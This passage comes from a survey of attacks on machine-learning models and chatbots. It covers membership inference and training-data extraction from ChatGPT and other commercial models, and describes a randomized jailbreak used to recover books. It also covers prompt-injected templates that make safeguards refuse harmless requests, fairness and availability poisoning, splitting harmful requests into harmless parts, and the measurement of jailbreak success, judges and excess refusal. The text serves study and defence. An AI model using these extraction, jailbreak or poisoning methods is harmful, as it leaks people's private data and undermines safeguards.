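Suppose the attacker tries this on five members and five non-members, with these losses:

| | Losses |
|---|---|
| Members | 0.01, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.60 |
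| Non-members | 0.005, 0.30, 0.70, 1.20, 2.50 |

With a threshold of 0.2, eight of the attacker's ten guesses are right. Four of the five members fall below the threshold, a true-positive rate of 80 per cent, and so does one of the five non-members, a false-positive rate of 20 per cent.

The attack performs much worse if the attacker must avoid all false positives. The threshold then has to be 0.005 or lower, and the attack finds no members. The non-member with the lowest loss sets this limit, and it may be a very typical example that any decent model would get right.

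False positives also matter more when members are rare. If 1,000 people out of a million were in the training data, the same rates would give 800 true positives and 199,800 false positives, so only 0.4 per cent of the people labelled as members would be members.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, found this problem in a real classifier. They trained it on half of the CIFAR-10 photographs and used the other half as non-members. The threshold attack was right about 60 per cent of the time overall. Yet among the 1 per cent of photographs with the lowest losses, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48 per cent of the time. Among the 1 per cent with the highest losses it was always right, so it could reliably identify only non-members. They argued that researchers should report the true-positive rate at a very low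 false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the threshold attack's true-positive rate was zero.

Their own attack adjusts for how hard each record is. It trains many shadow models, half of them with the record and half without, and compares how likely the target's confidence $s$ would be in each case:

$$\Lambda=\frac{p(s\mid\text{record in the training data})}{p(s\mid\text{record not in the training data})}.$$

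Suppose the target has a loss of 0.05 on each of two photographs. The first shows a typical cat, and shadow models that never trained on it may also have losses near 0.05, so the ratio is close to 1 and the attacker learns little. Shadow models that never trained on the second, a strange picture, usually have a loss of 3 on it, so the target's loss of 0.05 is strong evidence that the target did train on it.

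Using 256 shadow models, this attack found 8.4 per cent of the members in CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Its overall accuracy was only 63.8 per cent, barely above the threshold attack's, which shows that overall accuracy is a poor measure of the danger to any one person. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) still tests mainly at low false-positive rates, where it reports a true-positive rate more than 25 per cent higher than that of strong earlier attacks.

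### Members and non-members in web text

Carlini and colleagues trained on half of CIFAR-10, so each photograph in the dataset either was or wasn't in the training data. Rando and colleagues argue that there is no such clear answer about whether a text was in a language model's training data, because that data contains so many copies and near-copies. For example, a model may be able to recount much of the plot of a Harry Potter novel from encyclopedia pages and reviews without having trained on the novel.

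Suppose a newspaper article also appears on three other websites, and the developer collected it from one of them. The model's loss on the article is the same whichever copy the developer used. A low loss may be evidence that the training data included the article, but the newspaper can't use it to determine whether the developer took the text from the newspaper's own page.

Testing an attack is also difficult because the tester needs known members and non-members that are otherwise alike, and most developers don't disclose their training data. Some researchers have gathered non-members afterwards, but Rando and colleagues warn that these often differ from the members in other ways. If all the non-members are recent articles, for example, an attack could score well just by recognising recent events.

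For a small classifier, a tester can determine whether a record was in the training data by retraining the model without it. As with poisoning, retraining a large language model is too expensive for this. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that measuring true positives at low false-positive rates would also take too many training runs. Even the attack by Carlini and colleagues did much worse on text at a modest scale. Against a small GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia articles, it identified 1.4 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

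### Extracting training text from ChatGPT

In training-data extraction, an attacker gets a model to write out a long passage from its training data. This is better evidence than a low loss that the model was trained on the passage, because a long exact match is very unlikely to be chance. The attacker also gets the text itself, though the match doesn't show which copy of the text the developer used.

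In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) counted a passage as extracted if the model produced at least 50 consecutive tokens that appeared word for word in known web text. They chose 50 because, apart from quotations, newly published news articles shared no more than 25 consecutive tokens with older text.

Models without chat training reproduced their training data without any special attack. Nasr and colleagues gave them short random snippets from Wikipedia and let them continue the text. Larger models generally copied more. For the LLaMA models, copied passages made up 0.29 per cent of the output at 7 billion weights and 0.79 per cent at 65 billion.

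ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) seemed far safer because, when the researchers adapted the same method to it, only 0.02 per cent of its output was copied from its training data. They then found a type of prompt that made the model drop its chat style and write ordinary web text, as a model does before chat training. With this type of prompt, it produced training text about 150 times as often.

Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 different passages for $200 in fees. The passages included computer code, whole poems and parts of research papers, and the longest had over 4,000 characters. The researchers also searched 15,000 outputs for personal details such as phone numbers and email addresses, and confirmed that 16.9 per cent contained memorised personal information.

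These counts are probably too low. The researchers identified copied text by comparing outputs with nine terabytes of web data, which could not include everything in ChatGPT's training set. They also searched the web by hand for 494 outputs and found 150, only 70 of which were in their collection.

An ordinary attacker doesn't have such a collection, but Nasr and colleagues showed that membership inference can help tell memorised text from invented text. They compared how predictable each output was to the model with how far a standard compression program could shrink it. Repetitive text is predictable and compresses well, but if a passage is predictable to the model and compresses poorly, the model has probably memorised it.

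### How much chat and safety training had hidden

To find out how much ChatGPT's training had concealed, Nasr and colleagues took 1,000 of the longest passages they had extracted. They gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each and asked it for the rest. They did the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that follows instructions but isn't built for conversation.

| Test | ChatGPT | Instruct model |
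|---|---|---|
| Copied share of output under ordinary prompting | 0.02% | 0.85% |
| Known passages completed exactly | 3.5% | 75% |

ChatGPT had memorised all of these passages, since it had already produced each one under attack. A tester who used only ordinary prompts would have missed more than 90% of them. The instruct model's results suggest that the text came from pre-training and remained after whatever later training each model received.

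It is harder to say how much of this was due to safety training. Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests for training data, but chat training also makes extraction harder, because a model that has learned to reply to a message won't simply continue it. The instruct model had some safety training too. The large gap between the two models may therefore be due more to the conversational format than to refusals.

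Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the weakness and waited 90 days before publishing. The attack was specific to this model and, as far as they knew, did not work on any other commercial model they tested.

### Books from newer chatbots

Two years later, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover whole books from four commercial chatbots. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked for the next words. If that worked, they kept asking for more until the model refused, reached the end or used up their budget.

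Two of the models refused the first request. For those, the researchers used a simple jailbreak that sends many randomly altered versions of the instruction until one gets through. They then measured how much of the book appeared in long, nearly exact passages. These are the results of one run per model on the first Harry Potter novel:

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the book recovered |
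|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, so its safeguards limited how much text leaked even after a successful jailbreak. Claude's safeguards blocked only a few hundred attempts and then failed almost completely. The settings differed between models, so the table is not a fair ranking. Ahmed and colleagues ran the experiments in August and September 2025, and companies have since released newer models. When the researchers checked again that December, the method still worked on some of the systems.

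The novel is an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an open model was known to have memorised, and even so, most of their experiments recovered no more than 10 per cent of a book. Extracting a published novel is also more a copyright problem than a privacy one. A famous book has many copies and quotations online, whereas a private person's address may appear on a single page, so these results are weak evidence of how easily someone could extract the address. The earlier ChatGPT attack is better evidence of the risk to privacy, although the attacker could not choose whose data it recovered.

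### Poisoning a classifier against one group

A fairness attack on a classifier needs a measure of unfairness. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan. A common measure is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

$$\Delta=P(\text{approved}\mid\text{group A})-P(\text{approved}\mid\text{group B}).$$

If the model approves 60 per cent of group A and 45 per cent of group B, the gap is 15 percentage points. A gap can exist without an attack, so the effect of an attack is how much it widens the gap.

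This can require very little poison, as a small example shows. The bank's model uses only the applicant's district, and approves a district if borrowers there repaid at least half of their past loans. In the bank's records, borrowers repaid 70 of 100 loans in the north and 55 of 100 in the south. The model therefore approves everyone, and the gap is zero.

An attacker now adds 11 false records of unpaid loans in the south. The repayment rate there falls to 55 out of 111, just under half, and the model starts rejecting the whole district. If 80 per cent of group A's applicants live in the north but only 30 per cent of group B's, the gap between the groups' approval rates rises to 50 points.

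The model never used anyone's group, so a check for whether it did would find nothing. Its accuracy on the 200 genuine records falls only from 62.5 to 57.5 per cent, which the bank might attribute to chance.

Real attacks have to find such weak spots in more complicated models. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) treated this search as the same two-level optimisation problem as other poisoning attacks, but made the disparity between groups the attacker's objective, and used gradients to choose the poisoned records. The attack worked with white-box access, and also when they developed the poison on a substitute model and transferred it to the target.

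Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2021) proposed two further methods in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*. One places poisoned records near those of chosen people in the data, so that the model makes wrong decisions about similar people. The other searches for records that strengthen the statistical link between a person's group and the decision.

### Biased answers from chatbots

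A chatbot does not normally make favourable or unfavourable decisions that testers can count, so they have to give it a task that produces them or look for prejudice in its text. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, did both. In one test, the models read stereotyped statements about various groups and had to agree or disagree. They mostly rejected the statements under a neutral system prompt, but hostile system prompts could make them agree. GPT-4 was more likely than GPT-3.5 to agree when the hostile prompt singled out a particular group, probably because it followed instructions more closely.

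In another test, the models predicted from a short description whether a person had a high income. The gap between their predictions for men and women depended partly on the worked examples in the prompt, and examples that linked sex with income could widen it. This resembles poisoning, except that the bad examples affect only the conversation that contains them. Both models are now several generations old, so the tests are mainly of historical interest.

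The two fields differ in who is harmed. The poisoned loan model harms applicants who have nothing to do with the attack. When a user jailbreaks a chatbot into writing something prejudiced, usually only that user sees it, unless they publish it. This attack fits better under misuse than under fairness, because it produces forbidden text much like any other jailbreak and doesn't change how the chatbot treats everyone else.

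To make a chatbot unfair to other people, an attacker has to affect conversations that the attacker takes no part in. *Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models* (Debar, Laskov and colleagues, 2024) lists systematic bias across all of a model's answers as one possible objective, separate from the disclosure of private data. Poisoning is an obvious way to attempt this. In their pre-training experiments, Zhang and colleagues came close by planting a lasting preference for one product. A prejudice against a group of people might be harder to plant, because safety training often counters it directly.

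Prompt injection could also make a chatbot's decisions unfair without a jailbreak. If an employer uses a chatbot to rank job applications, hidden text in a document the chatbot consults could make it rank some applicants lower than it should.

### Where a jailbreak is needed

Surveys of jailbreaks give little coverage to attacks on privacy or fairness. Dong and colleagues compare 41 attacks in a table that lists the property each one targets. Harmful content appears in 31 entries. Only four include leaks of private information, and only one of those has privacy as its sole target. Two include fairness or bias, both alongside harmful content. Three others aim to expose an application's hidden prompt, which breaches confidentiality but need not involve personal data.

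The numbers are small partly because the table is meant to compare ways around safeguards. The six attacks on privacy or fairness also work in unusual ways. Only one, the set of attacks from *Jailbroken*, relies on what a user types. Of the two aimed at fairness or bias, one poisons the documents that a model looks up and the other alters the model's internal states. Of the three remaining privacy attacks, two fine-tune the model and one controls how an open model chooses its tokens.

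Attackers can use fine-tuning to extract private data from a model. Dong and colleagues describe an attack in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on only ten examples of personal information made it much more likely to disclose such information when asked.

An attack on privacy needs a jailbreak only when the model's refusal is what keeps the information from the attacker. In the book experiment, Claude and GPT-4.1 refused to continue the text, so the researchers had to jailbreak them, but Gemini and Grok complied without a jailbreak.

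Membership inference rarely involves a refusal. The attacker submits an ordinary record and reads the probabilities the model returns. If a chatbot returns only text, the company has withheld the probabilities, and a jailbreak can't recover them because it changes only what the model writes.

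## Attacks on usefulness and harmlessness

Developers want a chatbot to help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. A jailbreak gets it to comply with harmful requests. Other attackers try to make a model useless to the people who rely on it, which NIST classes as an attack on availability. Availability attacks are older than chatbots, but safeguards have given attackers a new way to carry them out.

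### Poisoning that lowers overall accuracy

Availability poisoning, unlike a backdoor, is meant to lower a classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes the goal as making the classifier mislabel as many test inputs as possible without altering those inputs.

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a type of classifier that separates two classes with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each. The boundary depends mostly on the few examples close to it, so one well-chosen example can move it a long way. The attack works like this:

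1. Copy an example of one class and give it the label of the other.
2. Train the classifier with this example included, and measure its loss on a separate set of examples.
3. Work out which small change to the poisoned example would raise that loss fastest, and make the change.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops rising.

The trained model's decision boundary shifts smoothly as the poisoned example moves, so the attacker can calculate a gradient through training and tackle the two-level problem of poisoning directly.

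Biggio and his co-authors trained classifiers on 100 images of handwritten digits to tell two digits apart, such as 7 and 1. In the runs they present, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. A randomly chosen digit with the wrong label raised it much less. In one case, the attack took a 7 labelled 1 and straightened its lower part so that it looked more like a 1.

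The conditions favoured the attacker. One image made up about 1 per cent of the training data, and the attacker knew all the other images. The attacker also chose the label, which the paper describes as an important practical limitation. For example, a spammer can send any message to a filter's users but can't make them label it as legitimate. Results also varied a lot between runs.

### Making safeguards refuse harmless requests

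The gibberish backdoors described earlier can make a language model useless, but they require access to its training data. Safeguards give attackers an easier route, because they are already built to refuse requests. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, point out that a jailbreak exploits a safeguard's false negatives and that an attacker could exploit its false positives instead. The dishonest merchant who wanted a spam filter to block a competitor's customers was also trying to cause false positives.

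In the main scenario, a user's software wraps every request in a template before sending it to the chatbot. The attacker alters the template, such as by exploiting a software flaw or tricking the user into downloading a malicious version. The chatbot's filter then blocks whatever the user asks. This is prompt injection, because a third party inserts text to harm the user.

An openly harmful sentence in the template would make the filter block every request, but anyone who opened the template would see it. The attacker therefore starts with such a sentence and makes it shorter and harder to recognise, while checking that the filter still blocks a range of harmless requests. If the attacker has access to the filter's weights, they use Greedy Coordinate Gradient to choose replacement tokens. Otherwise, they replace, delete and rearrange words at random and keep the changes that work.

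Zhang, Xiong and Mao also fine-tuned OpenAI's models on harmless questions paired with refusals. They used 10 poisoned examples for the plain attack and 20 for a version with a trigger. For the attacks on templates, the table gives the results with the attacker's text at the end of the request:

| Target | Method | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Altered template, with the filter's weights | 98.8% |
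| Llama Guard 3 | Altered template, queries only | 85.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | Altered template, queries only | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | Altered template, queries only | 15.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | Poisoned fine-tuning, no trigger | 57.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | Poisoned fine-tuning, trigger | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o | Poisoned fine-tuning, no trigger | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o | Poisoned fine-tuning, trigger | 12.5% |

The text in the first row averaged about 40 characters. When the researchers allowed only English words, 30 characters were enough to block 97.4 per cent of requests.

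Newer versions of Llama Guard did worse. With the text at a random position in the request, the attack's success rate rose from 53.5 per cent on the first version to 79.6 on the second and 83.5 on the third. A filter that reacts more strongly to any sign of danger would show this pattern. The experiment didn't test that explanation or the researchers' suggestion that GPT-4o resists the attack because it reasons better.

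Zhang, Xiong and Mao tried two existing jailbreak defences against the attack and found that both made the filter less accurate. With either defence in place, the filter caught fewer than 30 per cent of unsafe requests and blocked more than 10 per cent of safe ones, even when no attack was under way. As a simpler measure, they advise users who see many refusals to check what their software is sending.

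### Measuring excess refusal

Rando and colleagues note that a defence can trivially achieve safety by refusing everything. Such a model is useless, but its attack success rate is zero against every jailbreak. Jailbreak tests usually contain only harmful requests, so they don't measure this loss of usefulness. A classifier's accuracy is harder to game because the test set contains inputs of every class. If half of all mail is legitimate, a spam filter that blocks everything is right only 50 per cent of the time.

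Testers need to measure the share of harmless requests that the model refuses as well as the attack success rate. Suppose one defence lets 5 of 100 jailbreaks through and refuses 2 of 100 harmless requests, while another lets 1 jailbreak through and refuses 40 harmless requests. Most companies would choose the first, even though the second has a lower attack success rate.

The harmless requests in such a test have to look dangerous, because ordinary exam questions rarely provoke a refusal. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) reviews the available collections of such requests. XSTest contains clear cases, such as a question about how to stab a balloon to pop it, but it is small. OR-Bench is larger, but a language model wrote its prompts and some are ambiguous. One asks for an email that resembles a phishing attempt, supposedly to learn the warning signs.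 A developer might reasonably want the model to refuse that request, so it would be unfair to count the refusal as an error.

Small collections of prompts also give imprecise results. If a model refuses 75 of 150 prompts, the true rate could plausibly lie between 42 and 58 per cent. Beyer and colleagues argue that excess refusal should be the easier problem to fix, since testing for it requires only one answer per prompt and no search for an attack. Yet many papers on defences report scores on general ability tests but not excess refusal.

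### Two meanings of success

Harmlessness is harder to measure than accuracy because each answer needs a judge, and even people have trouble judging. Rando and colleagues remark that someone without expertise can't easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

A successful jailbreak can also mean either that the model answered a forbidden request or that its answer was useful to the attacker. Suppose an attacker sends 100 forbidden requests and the model refuses 20. Of the other 80 answers, 25 only restate the request, 25 are too vague or mistaken to help, and 30 are useful to the attacker. The attack success rate is 80 per cent under the first definition and 30 per cent under the second.

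The choice of measure also affects how effective a defence appears. If a new safeguard makes the model refuse the 25 requests that it previously only restated, the first success rate falls from 80 to 55 per cent. The second stays at 30 per cent because the attacker loses no useful answers.

Early tests checked only whether the model refused. Zou and colleagues searched each answer for common refusal phrases and counted the attack as successful if they found none. This method takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it can't distinguish a useful answer from nonsense. Most researchers now use judges, usually language models instructed to score answers.

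### StrongREJECT and the accuracy of judges

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a test around the second meaning. It contains 313 requests in six categories that the major developers all prohibit. A judge decides whether the model refused and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the two ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

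$$\text{score}=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c}{2},$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, $s$ is specificity and $c$ is how convincing the answer is. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 2 for being convincing has rescaled ratings of 0.75 and 0.25, so it scores 0.5. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both.

To check this judge against people, the researchers hired five labellers to rate 1,361 answers, produced with 17 jailbreaks on four models. The researchers then compared the median rating for each answer with the scores from several automated methods. The table shows how much, on average, each method over- or underestimated success on a scale from 0 to 1. It also shows how well each method's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

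| Method | Average error | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase found | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| Model judge, asked only about refusal | +0.354 | −0.291 |
| GPT-4, asked how harmful the answer is | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| Judge prompt from PAIR | +0.152 | 0.249 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench, a classifier built from Llama 2 | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, instructions to a model | +0.012 | 0.846 |
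| StrongREJECT, small fine-tuned model | −0.023 | 0.900 |

Searching for refusal phrases was a misleading way to compare jailbreaks, because the jailbreaks it ranked highly tended to be those that people ranked low. The GPT-4 judge comes from the fine-tuning experiments by Qi, Zeng and colleagues. They counted only answers with the worst possible score, so the judge's average error here doesn't show that their results were too high.

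Agreement with the labellers is a limited test of the judge because Souly, Lu and colleagues chose requests for which someone with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. Such answers are easier to rate, but this choice excludes questions that need an expert, where a mistake by the judge could matter most.

### Where judges disagree

Later tests found large disagreements. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) ran eight attacks on three open models, with 50 harmful requests each, and scored the results in three ways. One attack translated the requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated the answers back.

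| Scoring method | Translation attack's successes out of 150 | Rank among the eight attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase found | 144 (96.0%) | First |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 94 (62.7%) | First |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's instructions | 4 (2.7%) | Last |

Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 answers from Vicuna, one of the models whose answers the classifier had assessed. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English, apparently treating translation as the task. These answers contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help with the request either.

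The classifier was sometimes stricter than the model judge. For an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction, the classifier found no successes, while the judge found 56 out of 150. Without human labels for these answers, we cannot tell which was right. Nguyen and colleagues also replaced the model that normally runs StrongREJECT's instructions, so the earlier accuracy figures may not apply to their judge.

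Even judges that agree well with people on average can differ from each other on a particular attack. Beyer and colleagues ran HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT's small model on nearly 5.3 million answers. Both have average errors close to zero in the table above, but their verdicts differed by up to 25 per cent for some attacks and up to 24 per cent between models. The result of comparing two defences could therefore depend on the judge. Beyer and colleagues recommend using more than one judge and reading about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence.

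Repeated attempts magnify a judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly reports 1 per cent of harmless answers as harmful. If a tester collects 100 independent answers to a request and counts it as broken when any one of them is judged harmful, the chance of a false success is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

Repeated attempts can produce a recorded success even when the model has done nothing wrong. Genuine failures also accumulate over repeated attempts, so a tester can't dismiss every such success as an error. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of their 50 requests to Llama 2 a hundred times without any jailbreak. The success rate was 100 per cent when judged by refusal phrases and 50 per cent when judged by a model. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

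Judges are models too, and Rando and colleagues cite work showing that attackers can fool them. A jailbreaker has no reason to fool a researcher's judge, but an automated attack that keeps searching until the judge reports success may find an answer that the judge wrongly counts as harmful instead of a prompt that jailbreaks the target. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge blocks the answers the judge would have flagged, so its score may be nearly perfect even if harmful answers that both models miss still reach the user.

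### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

A jailbreaker needs a usable answer, but the jailbreak may make the answer worse. Souly, Lu and colleagues tested this by applying 37 jailbreaks to forbidden requests sent to a model whose safety training had been undone, and to 171 harmless exam questions sent to GPT-4o. Neither model had any reason to refuse, so a drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak's effect on the model's ability. In both tests, the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals in ordinary chatbots tended to lower the quality of the answers.

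That trend had exceptions. On each of three chatbots with safety training, the best single jailbreak averaged a StrongREJECT score of 0.74. An attacker who could pick the best jailbreak for each request would have averaged between 0.95 and 0.99.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, wanted a test that needed no judge. They took questions with known answers, mainly school mathematics and multiple-choice biology, and made models refuse them, either through the system prompt or by fine-tuning. They then jailbroke the models and checked whether the answers were correct. If $u_0$ is the original model's accuracy and $u_J$ is the accuracy of the answers it gives when jailbroken, the jailbreak tax is

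$$\frac{u_0-u_J}{u_0}.$$

Refusals don't count towards $u_J$, so the tax measures only the quality of the answers the attacker gets. In the invented example, 30 of the 80 answers were useful, so $u_J$ is 37.5 per cent. If the same model without safeguards would have given useful answers to 75 of the 100 requests, the tax is (0.75 − 0.375)/0.75, or 50 per cent.

The tax varied widely between the eight attacks. Showing the model many examples of forbidden questions with answers reduced its accuracy only slightly, as did fine-tuning away the refusals. PAIR, which rewrites the request, had a tax of up to 91 per cent on school mathematics with Llama 3.1 70B, where accuracy fell from the original model's 93.9 per cent to about 8 per cent. Since some attacks had almost no tax, training the model to refuse can't have destroyed its ability to answer the questions.

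An attack's success rate did not predict its tax. The tax was no lower for larger models in tests of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. Harder mathematics problems did not consistently raise the tax.

Nikolić and colleagues tested jailbreaks against the real safeguards of Claude 3.5 Haiku by rewording mathematics questions so that they seemed to be about bombs or drugs. The model refused most of them. PAIR and a related attack got answers more than 99 per cent of the time, but accuracy was up to 26 per cent lower than on the same kind of questions reworded to be about unicorns and other odd but harmless subjects. Unfamiliar wording alone therefore can't explain the loss.

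PAIR was among the most effective attacks on StrongREJECT but did very badly on mathematics. This may be because a rewritten request for a threatening letter can still produce a usable letter, while a rewritten sum may have a different answer. StrongREJECT also rates how convincing an answer is, not whether it is correct, so a fluent mistake could score well. For requests where details matter, the usefulness of PAIR's answers may be closer to the mathematics result.

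Studies disagree about how much capability current models lose when jailbroken (the "jailbreak tax"). *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) concludes that leading models keep theirs. If that holds generally, counting non-refusals will overstate the danger less than it used to, and developers can't rely on jailbreaks to make a model's answers less useful. They already had little reason to rely on this after the low-tax attacks of 2025.

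### Outputs that are never acceptable

Despite these problems of measurement, some researchers argue that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples. Rando and colleagues present the argument with a classifier that must label pictures of guacamole as guacamole but never label a cat that way. The same output is right for one input and wrong for another, so the defender has to get the relation between them right. A chatbot should never give instructions for building explosives, whatever the prompt. If $y(x)$ is the correct label for $x$ and $H$ is the set of forbidden outputs, the two requirements are

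$$f(x)=y(x)\ \text{for every } x \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x)\notin H\ \text{for every } x.$$

Harmlessness, the second requirement, doesn't depend on a correct answer to the input. A defender could in principle ignore the prompt, including any disguises in it, and check only what the model is about to write. This independence from the input also helps the attacker, because it is why jailbreaks have no perturbation limit.

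A model can meet the second requirement by refusing everything, but a useful chatbot also has to answer harmless requests, so it still has to tell them apart from harmful ones. The set $H$ is also not well defined. Beyer and colleagues point out that norms differ between communities, and that even a popular set of harmful requests includes questions about drugs that are legal in some places.

Rando and colleagues reply, drawing on *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov et al., 2024), that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless parts. Suppose a forbidden plan has five steps, each of which depends on a fact found in ordinary textbooks. The attacker asks for the five facts in separate conversations, then assembles the plan without the model's help. No single answer is in $H$, so a perfect output filter would let all five through, and the attacker would still get the forbidden information.

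The developer could add the five facts to $H$, but other people need them. If 1,000 people ask one of the questions and only one of them is assembling the plan, refusing to answer turns away 999 harmless users. Stopping this attack by filtering single answers therefore means accepting excess refusal. Watching for suspicious combinations of questions would turn away fewer harmless users, but the attacker can spread the questions over several accounts or several companies' chatbots.

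The reply doesn't completely defeat the argument. Splitting a request takes effort, and the attacker has to know which parts to ask for and how to combine them. Someone who needs the chatbot's help may not know this. Splitting also works poorly when the harm lies in the finished text, as with a threatening letter, because the parts are of little use until someone writes the whole letter. The argument from unacceptable outputs is strongest for harms of that kind and weakest for dangerous knowledge.

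Some developers have tried to detect signs inside the model that a forbidden output is coming, so that they can stop it whatever the prompt was. Rando and colleagues doubt this will work, because similar methods seemed to detect adversarial images until attackers designed new images to evade them.

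## How defences fared against attackers who adapted to them

Researchers who propose a defence usually show that it stops existing attacks. Adaptive attacks are a harder test, and image-classifier defences that stopped existing attacks often failed against them. Defences for chatbots have since had the same problem.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

In 2017, two researchers evaded all ten methods they tested for detecting adversarial images, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted, all presented as able to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the classifier still had adversarial examples close to ordinary images, but its gradient no longer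 pointed towards them.

Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly, while keeping to each paper's limits on image changes. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0 and 9 per cent for the six, and to 55 per cent for the seventh.

Suppose, for example, that a simple defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest ten before passing the image to the classifier. Values of 100, 101 and 102 all become 100, so a tiny change to the pixel has no effect and the gradient is zero. Projected gradient descent then has no direction to follow, which makes the defence look strong.

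The attacker can keep the rounding when computing the classifier's output but leave it out when computing the gradient. For example, suppose a pixel has a value of 100 and the attacker can change it by at most 8. If the gradient indicates that a brighter pixel would help the attack, the attacker raises the value to 108, which the defence rounds to 110. The rounding has helped the attacker, because the classifier's input has now changed by 10 instead of 8.

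Other defences altered each image at random, so the gradient changed each time it was calculated. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random alterations and used the average to guide their attack.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" lists signs that a defence is merely hiding its gradient. One is that a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, even though the white-box attacker knows more. This sign is much less useful for chatbots, because rewording a prompt often beats a gradient search even when the model has no added defence.

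By 2020, nearly every new defence for image classifiers came with an adaptive test, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, selected thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and got past all of them. Most added no robustness. The researchers chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, not at random, but they reported every defence they had selected.

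The original tests had missed the defences' weaknesses, often because researchers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Other researchers maximised a loss that didn't properly measure whether the classifier was wrong, so even a perfect search could have failed to find a successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. But no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and they concluded that adaptive testing can't be automated.

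### Adversarial training

Adversarial training survived these tests. In the 2018 study, the network from Mądry and colleagues still classified 47 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the attacks did not contradict what its developers had claimed. They had trained it by looking for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

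The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the allowed change $\delta$ that most increases the model's loss on an image $x$ with label $y$. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the loss is computed on the attacked image. In practice, the developer uses projected gradient descent to attack each batch of images against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to classify the attacked images correctly.

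For a linear classifier, the inner maximum can be computed exactly, because the worst attack lowers the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With 1,000 weights of size 0.1 and $\epsilon = 8/255$, the score falls by about 3.1, as in the earlier example. If the classifier relies on only ten inputs, each with a weight of 1, the score falls by about 0.3. Adversarial training therefore favours a few strong signals over many weak ones, even when the weak ones help on ordinary images. This may partly explain why robust classifiers tend to be less accurate on unaltered images.

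For a neural network, projected gradient descent only approximates the inner maximum, so the protection depends on the quality of the search. With an exact maximum, a low enough loss would guarantee that no allowed change could fool the network. A related defence in the 2018 study trained partly on single-step attacks, which need less computation, and kept only 15 per cent accuracy even though the limit on changes was half as large.

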